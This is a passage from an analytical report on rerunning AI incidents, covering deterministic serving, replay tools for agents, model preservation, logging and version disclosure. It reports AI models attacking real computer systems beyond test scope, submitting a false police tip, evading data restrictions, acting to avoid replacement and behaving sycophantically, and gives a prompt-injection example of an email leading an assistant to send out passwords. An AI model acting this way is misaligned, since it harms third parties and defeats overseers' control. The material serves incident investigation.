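Batch-invariant kernels are slower because they forgo some optimizations for particular batch sizes. In He's speed test, a server running a smaller Qwen model took 26 seconds to answer 1,000 requests with the default kernels, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds with an improved one. LMSYS reported an average slowdown of about 34% for SGLang later that month. One customer's need for determinism can also slow down other customers' requests. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a server that generated 845 tokens per second for ten ordinary requests. Adding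 one deterministic request forced the whole batch onto the slower kernels, and throughput fell to about 415 tokens per second. The paper suggests that this may be why people use deterministic modes mainly for debugging and verification.

The two main open-source serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, now have such a mode but leave it off by default. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still describes the feature as beta and lists models that developers have tested it on, including versions of DeepSeek, Qwen3, Llama 3 and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* describes a similar option that also works above temperature zero.

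Deterministic modes do not always give identical results. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested four deterministic set-ups of vLLM and SGLang. They required every run with the same model, configuration, prompt and sampler state to give exactly the same scores at each position in the answer, even when they changed the batch, the way the server split up the prompt, or its use of stored results. On Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four set-ups passed every comparison, while the fourth failed 381 of 384 comparisons of one kind. On Gemma 3 4B, all four had mismatches in every category, though vLLM's list of tested models includes only Gemma 2, not Gemma 3. A mismatch in the scores need not change the text, but anyone who relies on exact replay should first test the particular model and set-up.

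Lost speed is becoming a weaker reason not to run models deterministically. The deterministic modes that Xin and colleagues tested took between 1.67 and 10.3 times as long per token as the standard settings. Their own system, Detent, took only 1.04 to 1.17 times as long. It keeps many of the fast kernels but fixes in advance the values the software uses to choose among them.

### The same distribution, not the same text

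This variation doesn't seriously hinder a counterfactual rerun, because the new answers only have to come from the same probability distribution as the original. If the live service varied with load, that variation was part of the configuration that produced the incident, and a rerun can include it.

An investigator should rerun the incident at the original temperature and with a new seed for each run, because removing the randomness can hide the failure. Suppose the model's first word decides whether it refuses or complies with a dangerous request, and at the normal temperature it complies 30% of the time. At temperature zero it will refuse nearly every time, and an investigator who used that setting would conclude that the system was safe. A fixed seed causes a similar problem. SGLang's deterministic mode uses the seed 42 unless the user supplies another, so 1,000 runs with the default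 would give the same answer 1,000 times.

Load could still bias a comparison if every run of the original prompt took place on a busy afternoon and every run of the altered one at night. The effect on rates may be small. In the mathematics test, for example, changing 33 answers could move the overall score by at most 2.5 percentage points. But mixing the two prompts requires no extra runs. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) describes a testing framework that can run its trials in random order, so that changes on the provider's side are less likely to coincide with one condition. Random order also protects against changes in load.

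The number of repetitions depends on how rare the behaviour is. Setting 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, the chance of seeing it at least once, to 95% gives

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*),

rounded up to a whole number.

| Rate of the behaviour | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|
| 30% | 9 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 |

If a rare behaviour has probability *p* of appearing in each run, it takes about 3/*p* runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. For a behaviour that happens once in 100,000 conversations, that is 300,000 runs. An outsider is unlikely to pay for that many, but a service with a billion conversations a week handles that number in about three minutes.

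### When the exact text matters

Exact replay is useful when someone disputes that a transcript is real. If a user publishes a disturbing answer and the company calls it a forgery, an independent expert could run the same input with the same weights and seed. A match over several hundred tokens would be strong evidence that the configuration produces that text. It would not prove that the company served the text to that user on that day, since anyone else with access to the same system could have generated it.

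A mismatch between a rerun and the original answer would prove very little unless the original server had been running deterministically. In He's experiment, even with the right model and prompt and a temperature of zero, a genuine answer would have matched a single rerun at most about 8% of the time. Xin and colleagues point out that third parties cannot verify a model's work by rerunning it unless its output is repeatable. Nobody can fix this afterwards, because the deterministic mode has to be on, and the seed saved, when the answer is first produced.

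Engineers may also want exact replay to find a fault in the serving stack, but a deterministic mode can hide the fault by replacing the kernel that caused it. With Anthropic's 2025 token-selection bug, for example, rerunning a prompt with different kernels might have produced a good answer where the original was bad.

Pustozerova and colleagues note that incident reporting has no agreed purpose, and that reproducing an incident and gathering evidence for a court are different aims. For court evidence, they recommend planning for forensic use throughout the system's life rather than starting after an incident. A company that expects disputes over authenticity might do better to sign its outputs as it produces them, which is cheaper than making every answer repeatable.

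### Agents and their surroundings

Changes in an agent's environment often make an incident harder to rerun than the model's randomness does. Web pages and the agent's notes from earlier conversations may have changed or disappeared since the incident.

Hagar measured the effect of memory in 3,000 trials in which six models answered questions about the 2026 US midterm elections. Hagar kept the search results fixed and varied only the stored notes about the user. A note that the user preferred a particular publisher made that publisher 33 to 39 percentage points more likely to appear among the first three sources cited. A note that the user distrusted mainstream media raised citations of sources expressing misinformation or conspiracy theories by 6.3 points. An investigator who had the user's question and the search results but not the note would have been testing a noticeably different case.

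*The Trace Is the State* (2026) proposes that, for a rerun to be sound, everything that affects what happens next should be either recorded and restored, or genuinely random and drawn afresh. Anything else is hidden state, and a rerun with hidden state is not guaranteed to be sound. The paper recommends assuming hidden state exists unless someone can show that it doesn't. A chatbot with no memory can pass this test fairly easily, but an agent that browses the live web will usually fail it.

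The standard remedy is to save each tool's response during the original run and return it when the agent makes the same request again. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) describes a careful version that uses saved responses from both the model and the tools up to the step the investigator wants to change, then runs both live from that step onwards. Before returning a saved response, the software checks that the new request has the same content and comes at the same point in the sequence, and it stops the replay if either differs.

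### When the agent takes another path

Replaying an incident from saved responses can fail when the agent does something new. For example, an office assistant might read an email with hidden instructions, search the inbox for "passwords" and send the results to a stranger. An investigator who has saved the email and the search results deletes the hidden instructions and runs the assistant again. This time it searches for "meeting on Thursday", and there is no saved response because the assistant didn't make that search in the original run. Replay therefore works best in the least interesting case, when the edit doesn't change what the agent does.

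Even without an edit, a rerun can diverge from the record because sampling may lead the agent to a different action. If a fresh run has a 90% chance of making the same request at each step, only about 12% of runs will match the record for 20 steps, since 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12. The investigator can't just discard the runs that diverge, because the remaining runs are the ones that most resemble the incident, and counting only those would exaggerate how often it happens.

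The investigator can avoid this problem by studying a single decision. They can keep everything before the agent sent the file fixed, generate its next action several hundred times and count how often it tries to send the file. This doesn't require any tool responses, so none can be missing. Repeating the count without the hidden instructions shows how much they affected that decision. But this misses any effect the instructions had through earlier steps. In the example, they also caused the search for passwords, and the results of that search would still be in the context.

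Following a whole run requires simulating or restoring the environment. Hagar's framework can give an agent a tool that returns results fixed in advance for particular queries. This works well for a search engine in an experiment, where the researcher can prepare the results, but it is harder when an agent can type anything. Another model could generate the missing responses, but then the result would depend partly on how that model simulates, for example, an inbox.

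*ReplayRCA* (2026) restores the environment instead. It starts from the initial state, repeats every recorded action and checks that each response is identical to the original. It then changes one action and lets the agent continue by itself. As a control, it also repeats the original action at the same step and lets the agent continue. An agent that failed once may succeed on a second attempt by luck, and without the control, an investigator could attribute that success to the changed action.

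The method needs an environment that the researcher can reset and that responds identically every time. A test environment can be built to meet these requirements, but a real shop, with changing prices and other customers, usually can't meet them, and restoring a company's mailbox may require backups that nobody made. Even in a simulated environment, a researcher has to check that the reconstruction is good enough. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) treats this as a separate question and does not assume that a context that reproduces the original observations will also show whether a proposed repair works.

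### NovaFabric, a recorder for agent runs

NovaFabric is open-source software meant to save what such an investigation would need. In *NovaFabric*, Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026) describes the October 2026 version as a black-box recorder for AI agents. It intercepts an agent's calls to models and tools and saves each run in a folder called a capsule. The capsule can include requests, responses, software environment details and a note of any events that the recorder dropped.

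Three of the five functions called replay do not run anything. "Forensic" replay lets a person inspect the record. "Semantic" replay scores how similar the text of the saved responses is. "Exact" replay only reports whether a run meets the conditions for repetition, such as having a seed for every call.

"Mocked" replay runs the agent's program again with saved responses from the model and tools. By default, it stops with an error if the program makes a call that has no saved response or leaves a saved response unused. This is a sensible way to handle the branching problem, because the user learns that the run has diverged instead of getting a made-up result. However, because the model's responses are saved, mocked replay tests the program around the model and cannot show how the model would have reacted to a different prompt.

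"Intervention" replay, which Seyedkazemi Ardebili labels experimental, comes closest to a counterfactual rerun. An investigator can replace one of the model's answers and see what the agent's program does next. But if they replace a tool's response, the change appears in the new capsule without reaching the running program. So in the email example, they could not yet use this mode to remove the hidden instructions and see how the assistant responds.

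An incautious replay of an agent's run could send the confidential file a second time. When a tool call has no saved response and could change something, NovaFabric reduces this risk by running the call live only if the operator has explicitly permitted that type of action. However, it only reports other network connections during a replay and does not block them.

A user can seal a capsule with a digital signature, a timestamp and an entry in a log designed to prevent undetected changes. Checking the seal then reveals any later changes to the files. The signature proves only that the signer held a certain key, so NovaFabric separately reports how well that key is tied to a real identity. The seal also can't show whether the record was falsified before sealing. Sealing is optional, so many capsules may lack this protection.

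The documentation lists other weaknesses. The software is in beta and its file format may still change. By default, some tool connections save only a digital fingerprint of each response, which is enough to detect a change but not to replay the response. Capsules store model prompts and answers in full at every setting, and the scanner that removes secrets recognises only known patterns, so a capsule from a mental health chatbot would be very sensitive. The October report contains no new experiments. An earlier evaluation, also titled *NovaFabric* (2026), found several faults that had produced no visible error, one of which was still unfixed when the paper appeared.

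The most important limit here is that only the provider can preserve the configuration *s*, however good the customer's software is. NovaFabric has access to what passes between the agent and the provider, but not to the provider's weights, router or filters. A good capsule can preserve the context *c* for years, but not *s*. Seyedkazemi Ardebili therefore does not claim to replay hosted models exactly, and calls running the same prompt a month later a new experiment.

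## Keeping old versions runnable after an incident

A customer's recorder cannot save the provider's side of an incident, so a rerun months later depends on what the provider kept. A provider that says it still has an old model may mean only that it has stored the weights. It may be unable to restore the rest of the deployed configuration and run the model as it ran at the time. Even if it can, it may refuse to let investigators use the restored system.

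### Weights, configuration and access

Stored weights alone would not have helped much with the Claude faults of August 2025. Reproducing one of the strange answers would also have required running the old serving software on the right type of chip.

A provider can also restore a configuration without giving outsiders access to it. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems. The models were doing "capture-the-flag" exercises, which required them to retrieve secret data from a fictional target, and a configuration error had left them connected to the internet. For three of the incidents, staff restarted the model from chosen points in the transcript, edited the evidence it saw and checked whether its actions changed. One of the three involved an internal research model,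 which outsiders could not have rerun without Anthropic's help.

The reruns helped overturn Anthropic's first explanation. In July it had reported that the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they thought the targets were part of a simulation. But Claude Mythos 5 kept attacking when staff made it clearer that the internet was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, attacked significantly less often when staff added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The internal research model had stopped its attack during the original incident but continued in most of the reruns, so anyone who had only the transcript would have thought it safer than it was.

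Newer models would have been poor substitutes for Mythos 5. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

Access to a model is also of limited use without the original configuration. The exercises ran without the filters that Anthropic puts on its released models, and the company found that Claude Fable 5's filters would have blocked all three incidents. An outsider who continued one of these transcripts in a product with those filters would probably learn that the filters work, but would learn little about what the model would have done without them.

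### What Ezell and colleagues want kept

Ezell and colleagues make the most detailed proposal for what companies should keep. They separate what belongs in an incident report from more sensitive material that developers and deployers should keep and share with investigators on request.

| | In the incident report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted logs, or the parts that are not sensitive | Complete inputs and outputs of the model and every other component, including system prompts and reasoning, with timestamps and anonymised user and session identifiers |
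| System | Exact model and system version, temperature, random seed, links to public documentation | Training and evaluation documents, a change log for each version, scaffolding code |
| Tools | Each tool's name, version, instructions and permitted actions | What the agent did with the tool, what the tool returned, any errors, and the tool's state before, during and after |

Scaffolding is the code around a model that assembles its inputs and passes its actions to tools. Ezell and colleagues want separate logs for each component because a system may contain several models. If one model writes an answer and another checks it, a log of the first will not show why the second approved a bad answer.

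The change logs would record the data, feedback and training methods behind each update, along with any changes to the scaffolding. They would help an investigator decide which update to suspect. But an investigator can't rerun the old version from a description of a change, such as xAI's summary of the "white genocide" instruction, without the prompt, code or weights it describes.

Of the runtime details in the table, a counterfactual rerun needs the temperature but not the seed.

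In severe cases, Ezell and colleagues would give investigators technical support and let them run the original version at the company's offices or through a special API that exposes some of the model's internals. A precedent is the testing of OpenAI's o1 by the British and American government AI safety institutes, but they tested a model that the developer was about to launch. Investigators can use such access only if the version they want still exists, and after an incident the developer may already have dismantled it.

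### What providers have promised

The clearest public promise is Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025). The company promised to keep the weights of all publicly released models for at least as long as it exists. The promise also covers models it deploys for "significant internal use" from that date on.

Anthropic gave four reasons for worrying about retiring models, none of which concerned investigating incidents. In tests, some Claude models had taken harmful actions to avoid being replaced. Some users value particular models, and researchers still have things to learn from old ones. The most speculative reason was that models might have preferences or experiences that matter morally. The company also promised to interview each model before retiring it and keep the answers, but these interviews would tell an investigator little about an incident.

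The commitment leaves Anthropic free to withdraw models from use, and it has continued to do so. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models. An older version of the page, Anthropic's *Model Deprecations*, gave a minimum of six months. The notice that Anthropic actually gave has varied a good deal:

| Model | Announced | Retired from Anthropic's API | Notice |
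|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | 4 September 2024 | 6 November 2024 | 63 days |
| Claude 2 | 21 January 2025 | 21 July 2025 | 181 days |
| Claude Opus 3 | 30 June 2025 | 5 January 2026 | 189 days |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 13 August 2025 | 28 October 2025 | 76 days |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 28 October 2025 | 19 February 2026 | 114 days |
| Claude Opus 4 | 14 April 2026 | 15 June 2026 | 62 days |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 June 2026 | 5 August 2026 | 61 days |
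| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 September 2026 | 30 November 2026 | 61 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 23 November 2026 | 22 January 2027 (planned) | 60 days |

Anthropic retired Opus 4.1 in August 2026, so outsiders can no longer repeat the blackmail experiment on it through Anthropic's own API. They may be able to do so for longer through Amazon or Google, which set their own retirement dates for some of the Claude models they host.

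Requests to a retired Claude model fail with an error. This is inconvenient for an investigator, but better than silent redirection to a newer model, whose output the investigator could mistake for a successful rerun.

A model can also become harder to rerun before it is retired. Anthropic's 21 October 2026 API version rejects any request that sets the temperature or two related sampling values. Earlier API versions reject a changed temperature only for Claude 4.7 and later models. So an investigator who wants to rerun an Opus 4.6 incident at a changed temperature has to use an older API version, for as long as one still works.

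Anthropic made an exception for Claude Opus 3 by keeping it available after its retirement. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paying users can still choose the model in the Claude app, and others can apply to use it through the API. Anthropic chose Opus 3 because many users and researchers were fond of its character, and it has not promised to do the same for other models. The case shows that a provider can keep a retired model running if it chooses to, but the models investigators most need are seldom the ones people most want to keep.

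OpenAI publishes the dates when it will shut down its models, but a shutdown date does not show whether the company will keep the weights. OpenAI usually gives six months' notice, much longer than Anthropic's 60 days, but it has not always done so. In March 2023, it gave three days' notice that it would shut off Codex, an early programming model, and agreed to keep it available to researchers only after they objected.

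After OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, a family investigating a conversation from January could still have tested a model of that name through the API. But Kirgis and colleagues had found differences between the API and the app, so the family could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion about the original conversation.

Keeping old versions runnable gets little attention in discussions of incident response. Sidhu and colleagues surveyed the published safety frameworks of eleven developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. They compared practices such as bug bounties, output monitoring and incident response plans, but had no category for preserving old models. OpenAI's framework mentions an incident response plan but gives no operational details.

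### A version that was live for four days

The sycophantic GPT-4o update lasted about four days. If Anthropic released and withdrew a similar update, its promise to keep model weights would probably cover it, since the public had used it. But the promise does not define "model", so the company could count Claude Opus 4.6 as one model and treat a short-lived update to it as a variant that it need not keep.

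This is less of a problem on Anthropic's API, where the company promises not to change the weights behind a model ID. New weights should therefore get a new ID, which makes it easier to call them a separate release. It is less clear what would happen to a variant that a company tested on 1% of its app's users for a weekend.

Models that a company tests before release raise the same difficulty. The fourth of Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents involved an early checkpoint of Opus 4.6, a copy of the weights saved partway through development. Anthropic had not released the checkpoint to the public, and a few evaluation runs may not count as "significant internal use". Yet it broke into real systems, and investigators can rerun it only if somebody kept that copy. A better promise would cover every set of weights that answered a member of the public or acted on a real system, however briefly.

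The commitment also covers only weights, so Anthropic could fully keep it and still be unable to restore the system prompt, filters and serving software that were used with them.

### What storage and serving cost

Cost is a weak argument against keeping weights. Developers often do not publish the size of their flagship models, so suppose that one has a trillion weights, each taking up two bytes. A copy needs

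10¹² × 2 bytes = 2 terabytes,

which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Even at $100 per terabyte per month, a deliberately high assumption, it would cost $2,400 a year to store. A company that archived a new variant every week would add about $125,000 a year to its storage bill, or twice that if it kept a second copy somewhere else. Anthropic itself calls preserving weights a small and low-cost step.

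Serving a model costs far more than storing it, because its weights must stay in the memory of specialised chips. If each chip holds 200 gigabytes, the model needs at least ten of them, and more to handle users' conversations. At an assumed $3 per chip per hour, running ten chips all year costs about $263,000, over a hundred times the cost of storage. A provider would pay this for every old model it kept available, however few people used it. Anthropic reports that the cost and complexity of public access rise roughly in proportion to the number of models it serves.

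A provider can avoid most of this expense by storing old versions offline and restoring one only when investigators ask for it. On the same assumptions, using ten chips for three days would cost about $2,200. Paying engineers to get the old software working again would probably cost more than the chips.

### What a cold archive would need

A cold archive holds data that nobody expects to use often. To make reruns possible, it would have to contain more than the main model's weights:

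- the weights in the form that the servers actually used, including any compressed copy
- the exact text of every system prompt, with the times when it went live and came down
- the routers and filters, including any weights of their own
- the serving software and its settings for each type of chip, down to the compiler
- a record of which configurations were running at each time, and what share of requests each received
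- answers and log probabilities for a fixed set of test prompts, recorded while the version was live

With stored log probabilities, engineers could compare the restored version with the original in minutes, using the same statistics that outsiders use to detect changes in an API. Without this check, they might load the wrong system prompt or a slightly different copy of the weights, and investigators might never notice.

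Old archives will become harder to use as hardware changes. When a company retires a type of chip, its engineers will have to run the old weights on another type. This should be good enough for most counterfactual reruns, but it would not reproduce a fault like Anthropic's compiler error. A company that restored an old version once or twice a year for practice would find out which parts no longer worked before an investigation depended on them.

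The company that runs the model cannot archive everything needed to rerun an incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. In 9 of AISI's 43 runs of a capture-the-flag exercise, Mythos 5 took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, which was its normal practice at the time but is no longer its default. To rerun the incident, Anthropic would have to supply Mythos 5 without its usual filters, and AISI would have to rebuild its old test environment without the connection to real targets.

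This investigation would at least start with a rate rather than a single transcript. Nine of 43 runs is 21%, and a sample that size is compatible with a true rate of roughly 11% to 35%.

### How long to keep things

How long to keep an old version runnable depends on how long incidents take to come to light. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was working for Anthropic, making up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The model filled in the tip form, writing "I may have information regarding this case" and claiming to recall someone who matched the description. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police on 7 October, nine days later.

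The harm was small. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police found the message marked as spam in the website's records, and that it had never reached them. But neither the police nor Anthropic noticed it for more than two months, and the police called the delay "unacceptable".

An obvious explanation is that Anthropic's instructions did not rule out submitting forms, although they told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. An investigator could test this by adding a rule against submitting forms and measuring how much less often the model filled in the tip form. They would need the full instructions, a copy of the page as it was in July, and a fake form, so that several hundred runs did not send more false tips to the police. They would also need Haiku 4.5. It was still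 available in early December, but Anthropic had promised to keep it only until 15 October, eight days after the company told the police.

In 2025, Anthropic's default was to delete customers' data after 30 days. Under that rule, the log would have been deleted on 17 August, six weeks before anyone at the company found the tip. Anthropic had evidently kept records of its own tests for longer. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several other kinds of case, including one in which Claude got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee.

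Other incidents have taken longer to find. The one involving the early checkpoint of Opus 4.6 happened in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't find it until August. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed the relevant ones. Staff came across them later while preparing material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. If it had deleted its logs after six months, it would never have found the January incident.

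These delays probably understate how long discovery takes, because nobody can measure the delay for an incident that went unnoticed until its log was gone. Automated monitoring will not catch every incident in time. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

A simple calculation shows how discovery times compare with the life of a model. Suppose that a version is in service for *L* days, that incidents are equally likely on each of them, and that discovery takes *d* days. If *d* is smaller than *L*, the version will already be out of service at discovery in a share of cases equal to

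*d*/*L*.

Anthropic retired Opus 4.1 exactly a year after the date in its name. If an incident takes 72 days to discover, the model will already be retired in 72/365, or about 20%, of cases. Anthropic published its assessment of the AISI incident 80 days after AISI's report. If investigators need the model for another 80 days after discovery, the share retired before they finish rises to 152/365, or about 42%. A variant that was live for four days would be gone after either delay.

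So a provider should keep the configuration for years. This would cost little, and the archive need not contain personal data, apart from what the weights may have memorised. Logs of what users wrote are more sensitive, and a single retention period would be too short for some and too long for others. Ezell and colleagues recommend a default period that a company extends when something needs investigation. They would also set a longer period from the start where an incident is more likely or could do more harm, such as when an agent can spend a user's money or reads material about weapons. For agents that can act on other people's systems, a year seems a reasonable minimum, since it would have covered both the police tip and the January break-in.

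### Privacy

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and crimes, and most of those conversations will never be part of an incident. Keeping all of them for a year in case one matters would expose many people to leaks and snooping. Removing names only partly protects them because, as Sidhu and colleagues point out, attackers can sometimes identify people from anonymised data. They also acknowledge that collecting less data makes incidents harder to trace.

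Redaction can also damage a rerun. If a chatbot gave out dangerous doses because the user claimed to be a nurse, a careful redactor might delete that claim. Investigators would do better to run the original text inside the provider's secure systems and publish only a redacted version. If the text has to leave those systems, they could replace the personal details with invented ones of the same kind, after checking that the behaviour appears about as often with the replacements.

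Ezell and colleagues accept that a full investigation may be impossible when a business customer has an agreement that the provider keeps no logs. They suggest that strict rules on who can get such an agreement might reduce some kinds of incident, such as misuse. A customer can also keep its own records, which preserves the context without giving the provider a copy.

Keeping weights raises a smaller privacy problem, because a model can memorise personal information from its training data and repeat it. If a company withdrew a version for that reason, the people affected might reasonably want it destroyed. Keeping it for a limited time, with tightly restricted access, would then be easier to defend than storing it permanently.

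### Theft and escrow

Storing an old version of a model creates another copy of its weights that could be stolen. A withdrawn version may be especially dangerous if it lacks safeguards that its successor has. But an encrypted copy on a disconnected drive is much harder to steal than a model running on thousands of servers, and a company that still serves similar models adds little to its risk by storing an old one. Investigators also do not need to take the weights away, because they can send prompts to a restored copy at the company's offices and take only the answers with them.

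An independent custodian could hold an encrypted copy in escrow, to be opened only under agreed conditions. This would fill a gap in Anthropic's commitment, which lasts only as long as the company does. But the custodian becomes another target for theft, and if the provider has the only key, losing it makes the copy useless. One solution is to divide the key among the provider, the custodian and a regulator so that any two of them can open the copy, but none can steal the model or block an investigation alone. The custodian would still need suitable chips, the serving software and people who know how to use them, so escrow without the provider's cooperation would preserve the weights much better than the ability to run them.

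### Trusting a provider with evidence against itself

After an incident, the provider usually holds most of the evidence and has the most to lose from it. It might restore the wrong version, by mistake or on purpose, and an outsider would have trouble telling from the model's answers. The provider could reduce this doubt by giving a third party a cryptographic hash of the archive on the day of release. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and changing even one weight would produce a different string. The third party learns nothing useful about the model from the hash, but can later use it to check that the archive has not changed.

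A matching hash does not prove that the provider served those weights to the public. Independent monitoring could help check this. If outsiders had recorded an API model's behaviour while it was live, for example with the letter and colour questions that Miao and colleagues use, they could put the same questions to the restored copy and compare its answers with records the provider could not have altered. This works only for versions that somebody was monitoring, and it would be much harder for a variant that existed only in an app.

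Outside investigators also need a say in what gets tested. METR's agreement with Anthropic runs for eight weeks, and both sides can agree to extend it. It lets METR see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who may share confidential information with it. This is much more access than most outside investigators get. To check the company's reruns independently, METR would also need to choose its own edits and run them on the original models.

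Anthropic published its own reruns even though they made its models look worse than its first report had. This is some evidence that a company can investigate itself honestly, although Anthropic still chose which experiments to run. Other companies may prefer to keep less evidence. Ezell and colleagues warn that uncertainty about legal liability can discourage companies from documenting incidents at all. A company worried about liability could, without falsifying anything, delete old versions and logs on a short, regular schedule. Unless the law required it to stop, most of the evidence would be gone before anyone asked for it.

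## Disclosing which version produced an answer

Suppose a provider served ten variants of a model in one month and kept them all, each with its system prompt and serving software. A user then reports a harmful answer from that month. If nobody can tell which variant produced it, investigators have to test all ten and may still not identify the right one.

Say the provider gave one experimental variant to 1% of its users. That variant produces the harmful answer in 40% of runs, and the other nine produce it in 0.5%. The probability that the experimental variant wrote this answer is then

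(0.01 × 0.40) / (0.01 × 0.40 + 0.99 × 0.005) ≈ 0.45.

After ten sets of reruns, the investigators can do little better than guess which variant produced the answer. If a short label identifying the variant had been saved with the answer, they would have known from the start which one to test.

The provider can often look up which version produced an answer. Ezell and colleagues note that people who report a problem to OpenAI can include a conversation ID, which the company can use to find the logs and metadata. But this works only if the company agrees to look before it has deleted the logs, so it would be safer to tell users the version along with the answer.

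### What an API response identifies

According to OpenAI's API documentation page *Create chat completion*, each response includes a unique ID, the time of creation to the second, and the name of the model used. The name is most useful when a developer has requested an alias, because if it is the name of a dated snapshot, the developer can log which version the alias pointed to at that moment.

TRACE, the framework Hagar used to test how stored notes affect answers about the midterm elections, saves the model name requested and the name the provider reported for every run. Hagar records both because the requested name may not refer to a stable model. A mismatch reveals a redirection the researcher might otherwise have missed, but the weights may have changed even if the names match.

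OpenAI's catalogue lists no dated snapshots for the alias `chat-latest`, so a developer has to compare the time of each request with the dates in OpenAI's *Changelog*. OpenAI changed the snapshot on 24 June 2026, when the alias pointed to ChatGPT's latest Instant model. It did so again on 7 October, and by then described it as the latest model for ChatGPT's Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise users. A request from September and one from November therefore went to different snapshots. The October entry gives no hour, so a request from that day could have gone to either.

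TRACE also saves the researcher's side of each run, including the system prompt, the tool definitions, the full context before each model call, and the exact request sent to the provider. It runs on a fixed release of Pi, an open-source agent program, so other researchers can inspect it too. The provider's side is still mostly missing, because a model name does not identify the router, filters or servers. In August 2025, for example, a correct model name would not have distinguished the faulty Claude servers from the healthy ones.

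OpenAI has offered developers something closer to what an investigator needs, a field called `system_fingerprint`. OpenAI's *Reproducible outputs with the seed parameter* describes it as identifying the current combination of weights, infrastructure and other settings, and advises developers to watch it for changes on the provider's side. Microsoft's *Reproducible output* gives customers of its Azure cloud service the same advice.

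Developers found the fingerprint confusing. In *AI model fingerprints are not unique*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user sent four requests to each of several models. The alias `gpt-3.5-turbo` and the snapshot `gpt-3.5-turbo-0125` each returned one fingerprint three times and another once. The user concluded that fingerprints were "fairly useless for tracking model updates". That is fair if a developer only wants to know when the model has changed, since a new fingerprint may only mean that the request reached a different group of servers. But an investigator would want to know about a change of servers too, and could have used the fingerprints if OpenAI had published what each one stood for.

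OpenAI has instead marked the fingerprint as deprecated, which warns developers not to rely on it, and its sample response for GPT-6 Astra omits the field. The sample does include the service tier, which affects price and speed. OpenAI says this is the tier that processed the request, even if the developer asked for a different one. OpenAI can evidently report how it handled an individual request, and could also report which configuration it used.

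### What an app shows

In a consumer app, the name on the screen may refer to several models. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* announced GPT-6 for ordinary chats on 7 October 2026. Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise subscribers got GPT-6 Sol, Free and Go users got GPT-6 Luna, and the Pro reasoning option continued to use GPT-6 Astra. A screenshot labelled "GPT-6" could show an answer from any of the three. The user's plan and settings would identify the model, but not the snapshot.

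Copies that users share can leave out even more. Since August 2026, Codex users have been able to share a read-only copy of a chat that omits the agent's tool calls and its command-line input and output. OpenAI has good reason to omit these, because they can contain passwords and private files. But after an incident with an agent, they are often the most important evidence, so the user should save them separately.

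ChatGPT users can already see a dated history of sign-ins and changes to their security settings, including device details. OpenAI could add a similar history of which model version answered each message. Few people would look at it routinely, but they could check it when they needed to.

Some companies publish their apps' system prompts, so Ezell and colleagues could quote a sentence about news after the model's training cutoff that Anthropic added to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's prompt in September 2024. They also suggest that incident reports link to archived copies of tools' public documentation from the time of the incident. Investigators should link to archived copies of prompts and release notes too, because companies can edit these pages later.

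### OpenAI's promise to announce subtle changes

On 2 May 2025, after a GPT-4o update made ChatGPT sycophantic, OpenAI promised to communicate proactively about updates to ChatGPT's models, "whether 'subtle' or not". It also promised to explain the known limitations of each incremental update. The table compares some later changes with the company's model release notes, as they stood in August 2026.

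| Change | Entry in the model release notes |
|---|---|
| 12 May 2025: GPT-4o's system prompt, to help it call the image generator | Same day |
| Less than a week before 6 June 2025: new o4-mini snapshot | None until OpenAI withdrew it on 6 June |
| 10 January 2026: less thinking time for GPT-5.2 Thinking | 25 days later |
| 22 January 2026: GPT-5.2 Instant's personality prompt | Same day |
| 3 February 2026: another cut to GPT-5.2's thinking time | Next day |
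| 10 February, 16 March and 28 May 2026: updates to Instant models | Same day |
| 5 May 2026: launch of GPT-5.5 Instant | None |
| Mid-2026: another update to GPT-5.5 Instant | None |
| 6 August 2026: revised GPT-5.6 Sol | None |

OpenAI clearly broke its promise in January 2026, and seems to have broken it with the o4-mini snapshot. It announced the last three changes in the table elsewhere, so they were not silent. Hall's *OpenAI just updated how ChatGPT’s most-used model works again, details here* quotes the company's claim that the mid-2026 update made GPT-5.5 Instant "much more fun to talk to". The updated model may be the version that OpenAI put behind `chat-latest` on 24 June, but outsiders have to guess.

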